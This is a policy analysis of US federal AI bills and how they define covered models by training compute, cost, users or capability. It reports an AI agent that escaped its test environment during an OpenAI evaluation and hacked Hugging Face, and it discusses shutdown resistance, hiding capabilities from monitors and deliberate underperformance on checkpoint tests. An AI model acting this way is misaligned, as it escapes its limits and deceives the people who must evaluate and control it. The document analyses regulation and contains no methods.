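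The third condition fits badly with the rest of the bill. The main duty is to evaluate a model before deployment, when users in the United States usually can't access it yet. Read literally, the definition would not apply until the deadline for evaluating the model had passed. A court would probably read it to include models that the developer plans to offer in the country.

The bill also covers data centers with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The 10^26 figure for models is a total number of operations, not a rate. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, 100,000 chips reach the data center threshold. Running at 40% of that peak, they could train a model to 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The 25,000 chips in the earlier example could do it in a little under four months, so a company can train a covered model in a data center well below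 the threshold. The bill doesn't specify a numerical precision. Many chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, which could halve the number of chips needed to reach the threshold.

Operators of covered data centers would have to report them, and sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to check the identity of foreign customers. These duties could help the government find large training runs that developers had not disclosed.

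Capability matters most after coverage is settled, when officials decide whether a developer may release a model. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would design an evaluation for the developer to run. The Under Secretary could then review the results and prohibit deployment if the model posed insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. This review could take up to 90 days. If deployment is prohibited, the developer could ask for a second review and then appeal to the Secretary. Each step could take up to another 90 days, so a model could wait about nine months.

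The evaluation measures how far a model raises risk above a baseline, defined as what a person could do "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". That baseline can include help from smaller models. Suppose 5 of 100 novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with books alone, 12 can with a model below the threshold, and 15 can with the new model. The new model adds ten successes over books alone but only three over the smaller model. As small models improve, a large model could pass the evaluation more easily even though more people could build a weapon.

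The Under Secretary may not require evaluations for any other kind of risk. A model that resisted shutdown could therefore pass, unless doing so created one of the listed dangers, such as a cyberattack.

### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced the first version of this bill, H.R. 6881, in 2023. It covers models trained on broad data with more than one billion parameters, according to BABL AI's *Proposed AI Transparency Act Introduced by U.S. Representatives*. According to BillTrack50's summary, it applies to companies whose models have significant monthly output or many users. These companies would have to disclose information about their training data and their models' limits, under standards from the Federal Trade Commission.

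The 2026 version, H.R. 8094, which Representative Sara Jacobs co-leads, keeps the one-billion-parameter minimum but has four alternative triggers. As LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* lists them, a company is covered if its foundation model has any of the following:

- high-risk performance
- more than 10 million monthly users
- more than 10 million monthly downloads
- training above 10^26 operations

Meeting any one of the criteria is enough, so the bill can cover models that the other compute tests miss. For example, training a model with two billion parameters on four trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, roughly one two-thousandth of 10^26, but its maker has to make the disclosures if 12 million people use it each month. User counts suit a transparency law because they measure how many people a faulty model could mislead, but they are a poor guide to whether a model could help a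 few people cause terrible harm.

Only the first trigger tests capability. LegisLetter calls it "high-risk performance", while the law firm blog Alston Privacy describes a model that poses significant risks to security, civil rights or public health. The difference could affect which models are covered. Under the first description, a model that is good at finding software flaws might qualify on performance alone, but under the second, its maker could argue that strong safeguards keep the risk low. The parameter minimum also applies to this trigger, so a dangerous model with 800 million parameters would not meet it.

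Fully open-source models are exempt, according to Alston Privacy. The download trigger would therefore matter mainly for models whose weights anyone can download but whose developers withhold something else, such as the training data, if the exemption does not count such models as fully open.

The user and download counts are also unknown until a model is released. The U.S. Congress text calls for transparency rules that apply "before commercial deployment" and throughout a system's life, but a developer below the compute threshold could release a model with no disclosures and become subject to the disclosure duty only when the model became popular.

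### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Lieu and Moran presented their July 2026 bill as one that covers AI systems by capability. The headline of *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to systems "that can cause catastrophic harm". The first definitions in the U.S. Congress text, dated July 13, depend on money instead.

A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US cloud price. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. Halving the price would double the number of operations needed to reach the threshold. The bill doesn't specify which date's price applies, so a system that cost $150 million to develop might fall below the threshold a few years later if officials used the new price. "Developed" is broader than "trained"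 and could include the cost of experiments and failed runs.

A "covered entity" is one that operates such a system or a product containing one, makes it available to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earns at least $500 million a year from it, counting affiliates. A retailer with $50 billion in sales but only $300 million from AI is outside the definition, while a software firm that earned $600 million from products built on another company's model might be covered. The Department of Homeland Security would update both definitions every year and would have to consider capability, among other factors.

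Covered companies would have to keep the means to stop a system and cut off its users. The department could order a shutdown once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines these incidents by a system's conduct rather than its capabilities. They include interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding a capability from a monitoring mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include loss of control, which the bill defines more carefully than S. 2938 does. Disobeying an operator counts only in critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context".

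The emergency clause requires an incident first, although the press release describes a power to shut down a system that *can* cause catastrophic harm. If a company's tests showed that its model could disable a power grid, the department could not order a shutdown until the model did something on the list.

Another gap concerns incidents that occur during testing or involve unreleased models. In the week before the bill was introduced, it became public that an AI agent had broken out of its testing environment during an internal evaluation at OpenAI and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roll Call reported that the agent combined a GPT model with one that OpenAI had not released. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a test, though the department could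 answer that testing ended when the agent left the controlled environment. It is also unclear whether the duties apply to an unreleased model, because the definition of a covered entity concerns technology that a company makes available to others.

### Superintelligence in S. 2938

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, all of three characteristics. Under the U.S. Congress text, such AI must give software or a device the ability to:

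- work effectively without human direction for "long stretches of time" in open-ended settings, pursuing broad objectives
- match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks
- "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control, posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity

The definition requires every item on the list, so it excludes a system that beats every expert at answering questions but stops after each answer. It also excludes an agent that runs a company for a year but can't change its own functions.

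The wording of each item is loose. The bill doesn't define a "long stretch", which could be a day or a year. "Human" could mean an average adult, a professional or the best specialist in each field. Applying "most domains or tasks" requires a list of them, and the result depends on whether medicine counts as one domain or many. The self-modification clause is the easiest to meet because it contains two hedges, "potentially" and "could plausibly". Because "can easily be modified" precedes them, the clause could apply to a system that, once modified, might be able to do something that might escape control.

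Because the bill uses the term only to direct the Energy Department's research, this vagueness does not affect any company's duties.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses a similar phrase to make some systems illegal. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and released its text, with a different definition, on September 23. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the later version.

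| Element | S. 2938 | Sanders–Casar summary, September 3 | Sanders–Casar bill, September 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Matches or exceeds them in most domains or tasks | Matches or exceeds them in a broad range of domains or tasks | Beats them in most domains or tasks |
| Long autonomous operation | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Self-modification | Required | Not required | Not required |
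| Alternative route to coverage | None | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity | Can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| Effect of the definition | Research | Ban | Ban |

The ban covers any system that meets either of its two conditions. Under the first, a question-answering system with no autonomy would be illegal if it outperformed people in most domains, although it would not meet S. 2938's definition of superintelligence. The second condition could cover a much narrower system, such as one that was excellent at designing pathogens and planning their release but poor at everything else.

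The changes between September 3 and September 23 made the first condition harder to meet. "Most" domains is a stricter requirement than "a broad range", since a system could match people in twenty fields and still trail them in eighty. Dropping "match" also excludes systems that are only as good as people. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability".

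The second condition is hard to test. Nobody can ask a model to disempower humanity and see whether it succeeds, so a laboratory would have to test whether the model can do parts of the plan, such as hacking, persuading people and copying itself to other computers, and estimate whether those abilities together would be enough. A September 3 summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example. Undermining a government takes much less than overthrowing one, and a model that could run a large disinformation campaign might be able to do it.

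The bill also sets a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the one in S. 2938. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with at least that many operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced systems.

Casar described a further category, systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reported that the bill would ban such systems, whereas Stan described self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference matters because even bluffing at poker is deception,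 so a literal ban on systems that can deceive people could cover almost every large language model. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, which suggests that he meant something narrower.

### Vague words in a study and in a ban

If two Energy Department officials disagree about what "most domains" means, they can report both interpretations to Congress, and the disagreement may even be useful. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, an engineer whose interpretation is judged wrong could face up to 20 years in prison, and the company could face what the September 3 summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

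Suppose a laboratory tests a model on 1,000 cognitive tasks. It beats the average adult on 900, the average professional on 550 and the best specialist on 200. The model would be illegal under the first two comparisons but legal under the third. A different list of tasks could reverse any of these results. Press accounts of the bill mention neither a list of tasks nor a comparison group.

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, or that leaves too much to prosecutors' discretion. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". A developer could argue that "most domains or tasks" is just as vague. The government could reasonably answer that the clause in *Johnson* made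 judges imagine the typical version of a crime, while a jury in a superintelligence case could look at test results for an actual system. The jury would still need to know which people the system had to outperform.

Vagueness can also weaken a ban. Prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, so a company with good lawyers might keep building while experts argue over the list of tasks. Smaller firms, which can't afford a legal fight, might abandon harmless work.

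A drafter could replace the broad words with measurable features, but precise rules are easier to design around. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 covered certain rifles with two or more listed features, such as a folding stock and a bayonet mount, so manufacturers removed features and sold similar rifles. An AI developer could similarly train a model to score just below a published limit.

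Supporters of the ban could reply that a company doesn't need to know exactly where superintelligence begins if it stays well below that level. Sanders compared the industry to a car racing toward a cliff, and a driver can brake without measuring the distance to the edge. This argument is stronger for systems far beyond human ability than for those near the human level, where the definition starts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was needed.

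### Knowing before training

The main objection to capability tests is that a developer cannot know before training whether the law will cover its model. It can estimate compute from its plans and knows what it is designing the model to do, but it can't be sure what the model will be able to do. Results from smaller models help predict average performance, but a particular skill, such as exploiting software flaws, can improve faster or slower than the average.

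The usual reply is that testing can start during training. Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model, called checkpoints, and can test each one. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations could pause after every 2 × 10^25 to check for dangerous skills. If the seventh checkpoint could help make a weapon, the developer would find out with 30% of the run left. S. 5616 partly takes this approach. Its standards for adversarial testing apply during development and training, but its formal evaluation comes later. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, according to its September 3 summary, the new agency would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle".

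This reply works well when the law requires a developer to report a capability, add safeguards or wait for a review. It works less well for a ban on development, because by the time a checkpoint exceeds human performance, the developer has already built the illegal system. According to the same summary, the agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, so the sponsors evidently expect some systems to exist before anyone stops them. The summary doesn't mention protection for a developer that discovers and reports such a system, and without that protection a developer might prefer not to test.

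Checkpoint tests can also miss capabilities. An unfinished model often follows instructions poorly, and later training can reveal skills it already had, so testers may need to give each checkpoint a short version of that training. A model might do badly on purpose, which would count as scheming under S. 2938. Some capabilities appear only after training ends. Better agent software can let an existing model work for days instead of hours, which could bring it closer to S. 2938's definition without any change to its weights.

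A law can't use capability to decide which training runs need checkpoint tests, because nobody has measured it at that point. S. 5616 instead uses compute, starting at 10^26 operations, and the Sanders–Casar pause starts at 10^25. The objection therefore holds against a law that relies on capability alone to start a developer's duties, but not against one that uses compute to decide who must test and capability to decide what happens after the tests.

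### Models of late 2026

Current models probably meet parts of these definitions. The agent that attacked Hugging Face worked effectively and without human direction outside its test environment, which is close to S. 2938's first characteristic. But OpenAI had prompted it to pursue advanced exploitation, a fairly narrow aim, and the bill requires a system to pursue "broad objectives" and work for long stretches of time.

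An official could also find the self-modification characteristic in existing systems that help train new models, because the clause requires only a potential capacity that could plausibly escape control. Arguably, though, a model that helps build its successor is not modifying "its own functions". No public evidence shows that a current model could destroy or disempower humanity.

The comparison with people is the most contested element. On September 3, the day Sanders announced his bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Roll Call describes AGI as AI that could equal human reasoning, and superintelligence as something beyond it. Brockman had a commercial reason to praise the model, and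 his statement is not a test result. If Astra does qualify as AGI, it would meet the September 3 definition, which included systems that merely "match" people across a broad range of tasks. The September 23 definition would cover Astra only if it beat people at most of those tasks.

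## Whether training compute picks out dangerous models

S. 2938 and H.R. 9925 both assume that models trained with more than 10^26 operations need oversight and that most others don't. The figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which predates both bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the figure as still the reference point for most state bills on frontier AI. No known model had passed that threshold by early 2025, when Pistillo and Villalobos published *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. The officials who wrote the order had no models of that size to test, so they were predicting which future models would be dangerous.

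A compute threshold can cover a harmless model (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative). Researchers have argued about these errors more than they have measured them. They have no agreed test for whether a model is dangerous, and most developers don't publish their compute figures.

### The case for the threshold

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler made an early case for using training compute as a measure, when regulators were adopting it faster than academics were studying it. They favored using compute to find models that deserve a closer look, with capability tests as a supplement.

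Compute is expensive as well as known before release. At the rental price used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so a threshold at that level leaves out students, most universities and nearly every start-up without a list of exemptions.

The case also depends on a link between compute and ability, and there is good evidence for one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, often estimates the compute behind models whose developers have published no details. It fits curves relating compute to scores on several standard tests, using models whose compute is known, and then estimates the undisclosed compute of other models from their scores. To check the method, Epoch left out each known model in turn and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That error is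 small compared with the range of compute among the models tested, which was more than fifty-fold, so scores and compute rise together fairly closely.

But Epoch fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because developers get more ability from the same compute each year. The check therefore applies to models built with similar methods, and doesn't show that 10^26 operations will produce the same ability in 2027 as in 2024. The tests cover general knowledge and reasoning, and a model can improve at both without becoming much better at, say, breaking into computer networks.

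### How many models are above the line

Epoch's published list of models above 10^25 operations has 33 entries and stops at releases from mid-2025. Epoch rates its estimate as high-precision for only nine of them. For eight others, Epoch gives no figure but judges from the model's quality and the developer's resources that training used at least 10^25 operations. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch can't rule out that they reach it.

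Only two models on that list have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. By May 2026, according to CSIS, the three models Epoch was tracking above that threshold were Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Claude Opus 4 was no longer among them, and GPT-4.5 had been added, although the older list put it at 6.4 × 10^25. An error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction would place GPT-4.5 between 2.9 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26, so both placements are reasonable. Epoch allows even larger margins in its wider database, where it treats a "confident" estimate as accurate within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 30.

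A developer can tell from its own records whether a model crosses the threshold, but everyone else has to rely on uncertain estimates such as Epoch's. S. 2938 leaves the counting to the company, and a journalist or a rival could rarely show that a company just below the threshold had counted wrongly.

Two groups forecast in 2025 how many models would pass each threshold. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected the total compute used for AI, assuming growth of about 4.1-fold a year. It allocated 40% of that compute to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided this share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the largest training run, assuming growth of 4.6-fold a year, and extrapolated the number of notable models at each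 distance below it in compute.

| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | Count cited by Kumar and Manning |
| 2026 | Not given | About 10 | Epoch AI's median forecast |
| May 2026 | About 18 | 3 | Epoch AI's count, as reported by CSIS |
| Start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) | Epoch AI's forecast |
| End of 2028 | 165 (90% interval 103 to 306) | 81 (90% interval 45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning's forecast |

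In May 2026, the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations was less than a third of Epoch's median forecast for 2026. Seven more models would have to pass that threshold by January to reach even the conservative scenario. The number above 10^25 seems to have fallen, although a total of past training runs cannot fall. CSIS was describing models "currently on the market", so withdrawn models may explain part of the drop.

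Secrecy probably accounts for some of the shortfall, because Epoch can't count a run that it can't estimate. Epoch also counts a base model and its later versions once, whereas each version could need its own transparency report under H.R. 9925. But there is also direct evidence that developers have needed fewer very large runs than the forecasters expected. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability, and many took considerably fewer operations than that.

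### Gaining ability below the line

The most obvious way to get a more capable model from the same compute is to train it better. In Epoch's check, DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, took about 10^24 operations to train but scored as well on tests as a typical model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. A developer with the same advantage at larger scale could match a typical model trained with 4.6 × 10^26 operations without exceeding 10^26.

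This kind of progress may have sped up in 2026. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text or code before reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the logarithmic measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Larger training runs or better methods could produce such a drop, and the loss curve alone isn't enough to separate their effects. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and expects them to improve faster as AI does more of the research on them.

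In a comment on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user Vladimir_Nesov guessed that methods new in 2026 give about three times as much ability per operation. By his estimate, a model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations to train with the old methods would need 10^26 with the new ones, which is exactly the threshold.

Distillation takes even less compute. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model acquires much of the large one's skill without repeating its training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among ways to get comparable capabilities with substantially less compute. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators removed the clause. CSIS considered the removal sensible because a rule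 that names one technique misses small, powerful models made by another. H.R. 9925 also has no clause on distilled models. Ordinary fine-tuning adds even less compute, typically under 1% of the amount used to train the original model. A company that adapts a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations to find software flaws would add perhaps 5 × 10^23 and stay at about half the threshold.

H.R. 9925 expressly counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, and S. 2938 probably does too, so a developer can't leave it out of the total. The difficulty is that reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. The table compares Epoch's compute estimates with scores on AECI, a capability index, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Anthropic's figures.

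| Model | Epoch AI's compute estimate | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25, later above 10^26 | 137 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 140 |
| o1 | No figure, probably above 10^25 | 142.5 |
| o3 | No figure, probably above 10^25 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the largest compute figure of these models but only the fourth-highest score. The o3 model scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. If o3 began from a base model about as large as GPT-4o, its reinforcement learning would have had to use more than 6.2 × 10^25 operations, well over the compute used to train the base model, to bring the total above 10^26. OpenAI has not published how much compute o3's reinforcement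 learning used. A regulator who used a threshold of 10^26 operations to find every model scoring 140 or more would have missed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might have missed o1 and o3, and could have included GPT-4.5, which scored below 140.

The table covers a handful of models and measures general ability, so it can't show how often training compute would misidentify dangerous models. Epoch inferred several of the compute estimates from test scores, which makes the rankings by compute and by ability more likely to agree, but they still differ.

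A model can also do better after training if its user lets it compute for longer, for example by reasoning through more steps or producing a hundred answers and keeping the best. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could let a model below a training-compute threshold match those above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach". Ord reproduces a chart in which performance on a reasoning benchmark kept improving as the computation spent on the problems rose 10,000-fold. He doubts that the effect is unlimited, since a model at GPT-4's level might make poor use of 100,000 times its normal computation.

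Epoch AI does not infer training compute from the scores of reasoning models such as o1, because the extra computation they use when running could distort the result. The capacity for such computation also grows each year. Epoch's *Data Insights* puts the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year. Lawmakers could add computation in use to the threshold, but coverage would then depend, as Ord points out, on what each customer did with the model. The developer could not know at release whether the model would be covered.

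### Capable models below 10^26 in 2026

McCandlish did not name the Claude models that fall below the 10^26 threshold. Vladimir_Nesov guesses that they probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26. If his current guess is right, his earlier estimate of 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series was at least three times too high. According to backslashN, who started the discussion, McCandlish confirmed that his statement includes reinforcement learning.

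The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short cyber tasks and on longer simulated attacks. In its analysis, Opus 4.6 represents the level the best closed models had reached on the short tasks in February 2026. If Nesov's guess is correct, one of the models most capable of hacking that month was neither an "advanced artificial intelligence system" under S. 2938 nor a "frontier model" under H.R. 9925.

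AISI used that comparison to assess GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with weights that anyone can download. It matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on the long ones, which put it four to seven months behind the closed frontier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3, its successor, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index in October.

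GLM-5.2 was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but the evidence is indirect because there seems to be no reliable public estimate of its training compute. In May 2026, a month before its release, Epoch was tracking no Chinese model above that threshold. An older Z.ai model, GLM-4-Plus, has a low-precision estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A run less than three times as large would have crossed the threshold, and outsiders can't rule out that GLM-5.2 was trained on that scale.

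The evidence on compute is firmer for DeepSeek's 2025 models, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) placed below the threshold. Carnegie also noted that CAISI had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Weak safeguards matter more when a model can do serious harm. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that newer open models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, match older closed systems at hacking, cost much less to run, and have safeguards that users can easily bypass because nobody controls access.

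The 10^26 threshold may still separate the very strongest systems from the rest. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen. Neither developer has disclosed its model's total training compute, but Nesov puts Mythos above the threshold. The threshold seems to miss the level just behind these systems. On AISI's figures, open models, which anyone can copy, reach that level within about half a year.

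According to 凤凰网, McCandlish also cited the Hugging Face attack as a case that escaped regulation because the law relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. That example is less clear, because McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures. The models belonged to OpenAI, which asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 also counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack could have gone unreported even if both models were far above the threshold.

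### Compute as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known criticism of these thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her as saying that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that thresholds written into law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Governor Newsom raised a similar concern that year when he vetoed California's SB 1047. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

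Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, but argue that it is only needed to select which models officials look at first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" but useful because it is easy to measure, and opposes using it directly for high-stakes decisions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) separates rules about process, such as registration, from rules that stop a company from deploying a model. Registering a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork, while a rule that blocks deployment needs careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks, and criteria that officials can change.

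How well the reply works for a bill depends on what happens automatically once a model crosses the compute threshold. It works best for the lowest tier of H.R. 9925, where a start-up with a harmless model has only the basic duties. S. 2938 requires more, since the Energy Department can demand the model's weights, but crossing the threshold still leads only to testing.

S. 5616, the Romney bill, is closest to what defenders of compute thresholds recommend. It uses compute to help select models for evaluation, but officials base their decisions on the results, so a harmless model should face only a delay. The Sanders–Casar bill does not meet the standard set in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Its pause would stop work on any system at or above 10^25 operations before anyone had examined it, which would make compute the sole basis for a high-stakes decision.

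A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models, and most of these bills provide no later review of models that fall below it. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could not require tests of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations even if it already had evidence that the model was good at hacking. The gap is arguably worse in H.R. 9925, because the Secretary's emergency power applies only to frontier developers. If a company had never trained anything above 10^26 operations and released a model that turned out to be catastrophic, the bill would give the Secretary no power over it. The gap is smaller in H.R. 8094, the transparency bill, because high-risk or popular models can qualify even if they fall below the compute threshold.

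Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that no better test is available. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate AI risks well. This argument is weaker now than it was in early 2025, because AISI and CAISI have since compared the hacking skills of named models in enough detail to rank them. However, they have compared only a few models at a time, and open models only after release. A bill could keep compute as the automatic trigger and also let officials add a smaller model based on its results in such a test.

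### Other measures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because it improves when a developer's methods do. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought loss was much better than compute alone, but was unsure that it was exactly the right metric.

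Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing its loss curve and listing three drawbacks of relying on loss. First, loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index. Second, developers could shift the loss by changing how they train or how they format the test. Third, a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier way to gain ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would accept a loss limit as one part of a larger scheme but give an example of how to cheat it. They say a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and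 that it would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it is.

Loss would also be hard to use as a test of which models a law covers, because each company measures it on its own code and two companies' figures can't be compared directly. A statute would need an official test set that developers could not train on. A developer also can't know a model's exact loss until it has trained the model. Anthropic favors using several measures together, including general capability, skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what lawmakers worry about, but using them would again require defining capability, which is difficult.

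Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, it would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That number would be much steadier than under a fixed threshold, which would keep a regulator's workload manageable. But the moving threshold would still miss efficient models, and might miss more of them, since each record-breaking run would raise it.

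The simplest change is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expects that to affect his own company more than most because he believes its training is more efficient. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 to a proposed 10^25 cutoff. He said leading models use roughly 10^27, a hundred times more, and warned that the costs would hurt smaller developers and help well-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's version would avoid much of that harm by applying only to large developers, but it would still cover many old models. Epoch's mid-2025 list includes the original GPT-4 and Inflection-2, both from 2023, and few people would now think either needs a federal safety review.

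## Who may change a definition after enactment

Compute thresholds become outdated as developers get more capability from each operation, and dollar thresholds become outdated with inflation. Congress can always amend either. Several bills also give a federal official a role in revising coverage, ranging from sending Congress a recommendation to changing the numbers by regulation.

| Bill | Official | What the official does | Main condition |
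|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 | Secretary of Homeland Security | Determines which infrastructure is critical | Only within six sectors listed in the bill |
| S. 5616 | Secretary of Commerce | Recommends changes to the definition of a covered model | At least every two years |
| S. 2938 | Secretary of Energy | Proposes a new definition of an advanced AI system | No effect until Congress enacts a joint resolution |
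| H.R. 9925 | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Changes the compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Increases only |
| H.R. 9917 (AI Kill Switch Act) | Department of Homeland Security | Updates the definitions of covered technology and covered entity | Every year, considering capability among other factors |

### A new definition under S. 2938

S. 2938 allows the Secretary of Energy to propose, by rule, a replacement for the 10^26 definition. The replacement would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The bill does not limit what the Secretary can propose, so the rule could lower the threshold, raise it, or replace compute with a capability test.

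A joint resolution goes through the same steps as a bill, including the president's signature or a veto override. The Secretary's rule is therefore only a suggestion, and Congress could enact the same definition without it. Some statutes limit debate on such resolutions and guarantee a quick vote, but S. 2938 does not. A resolution could therefore stall in committee, as the bill itself has, and ending a Senate filibuster normally takes 60 votes. Even an uncontroversial correction, such as exempting protein models, would have to go through the same process.

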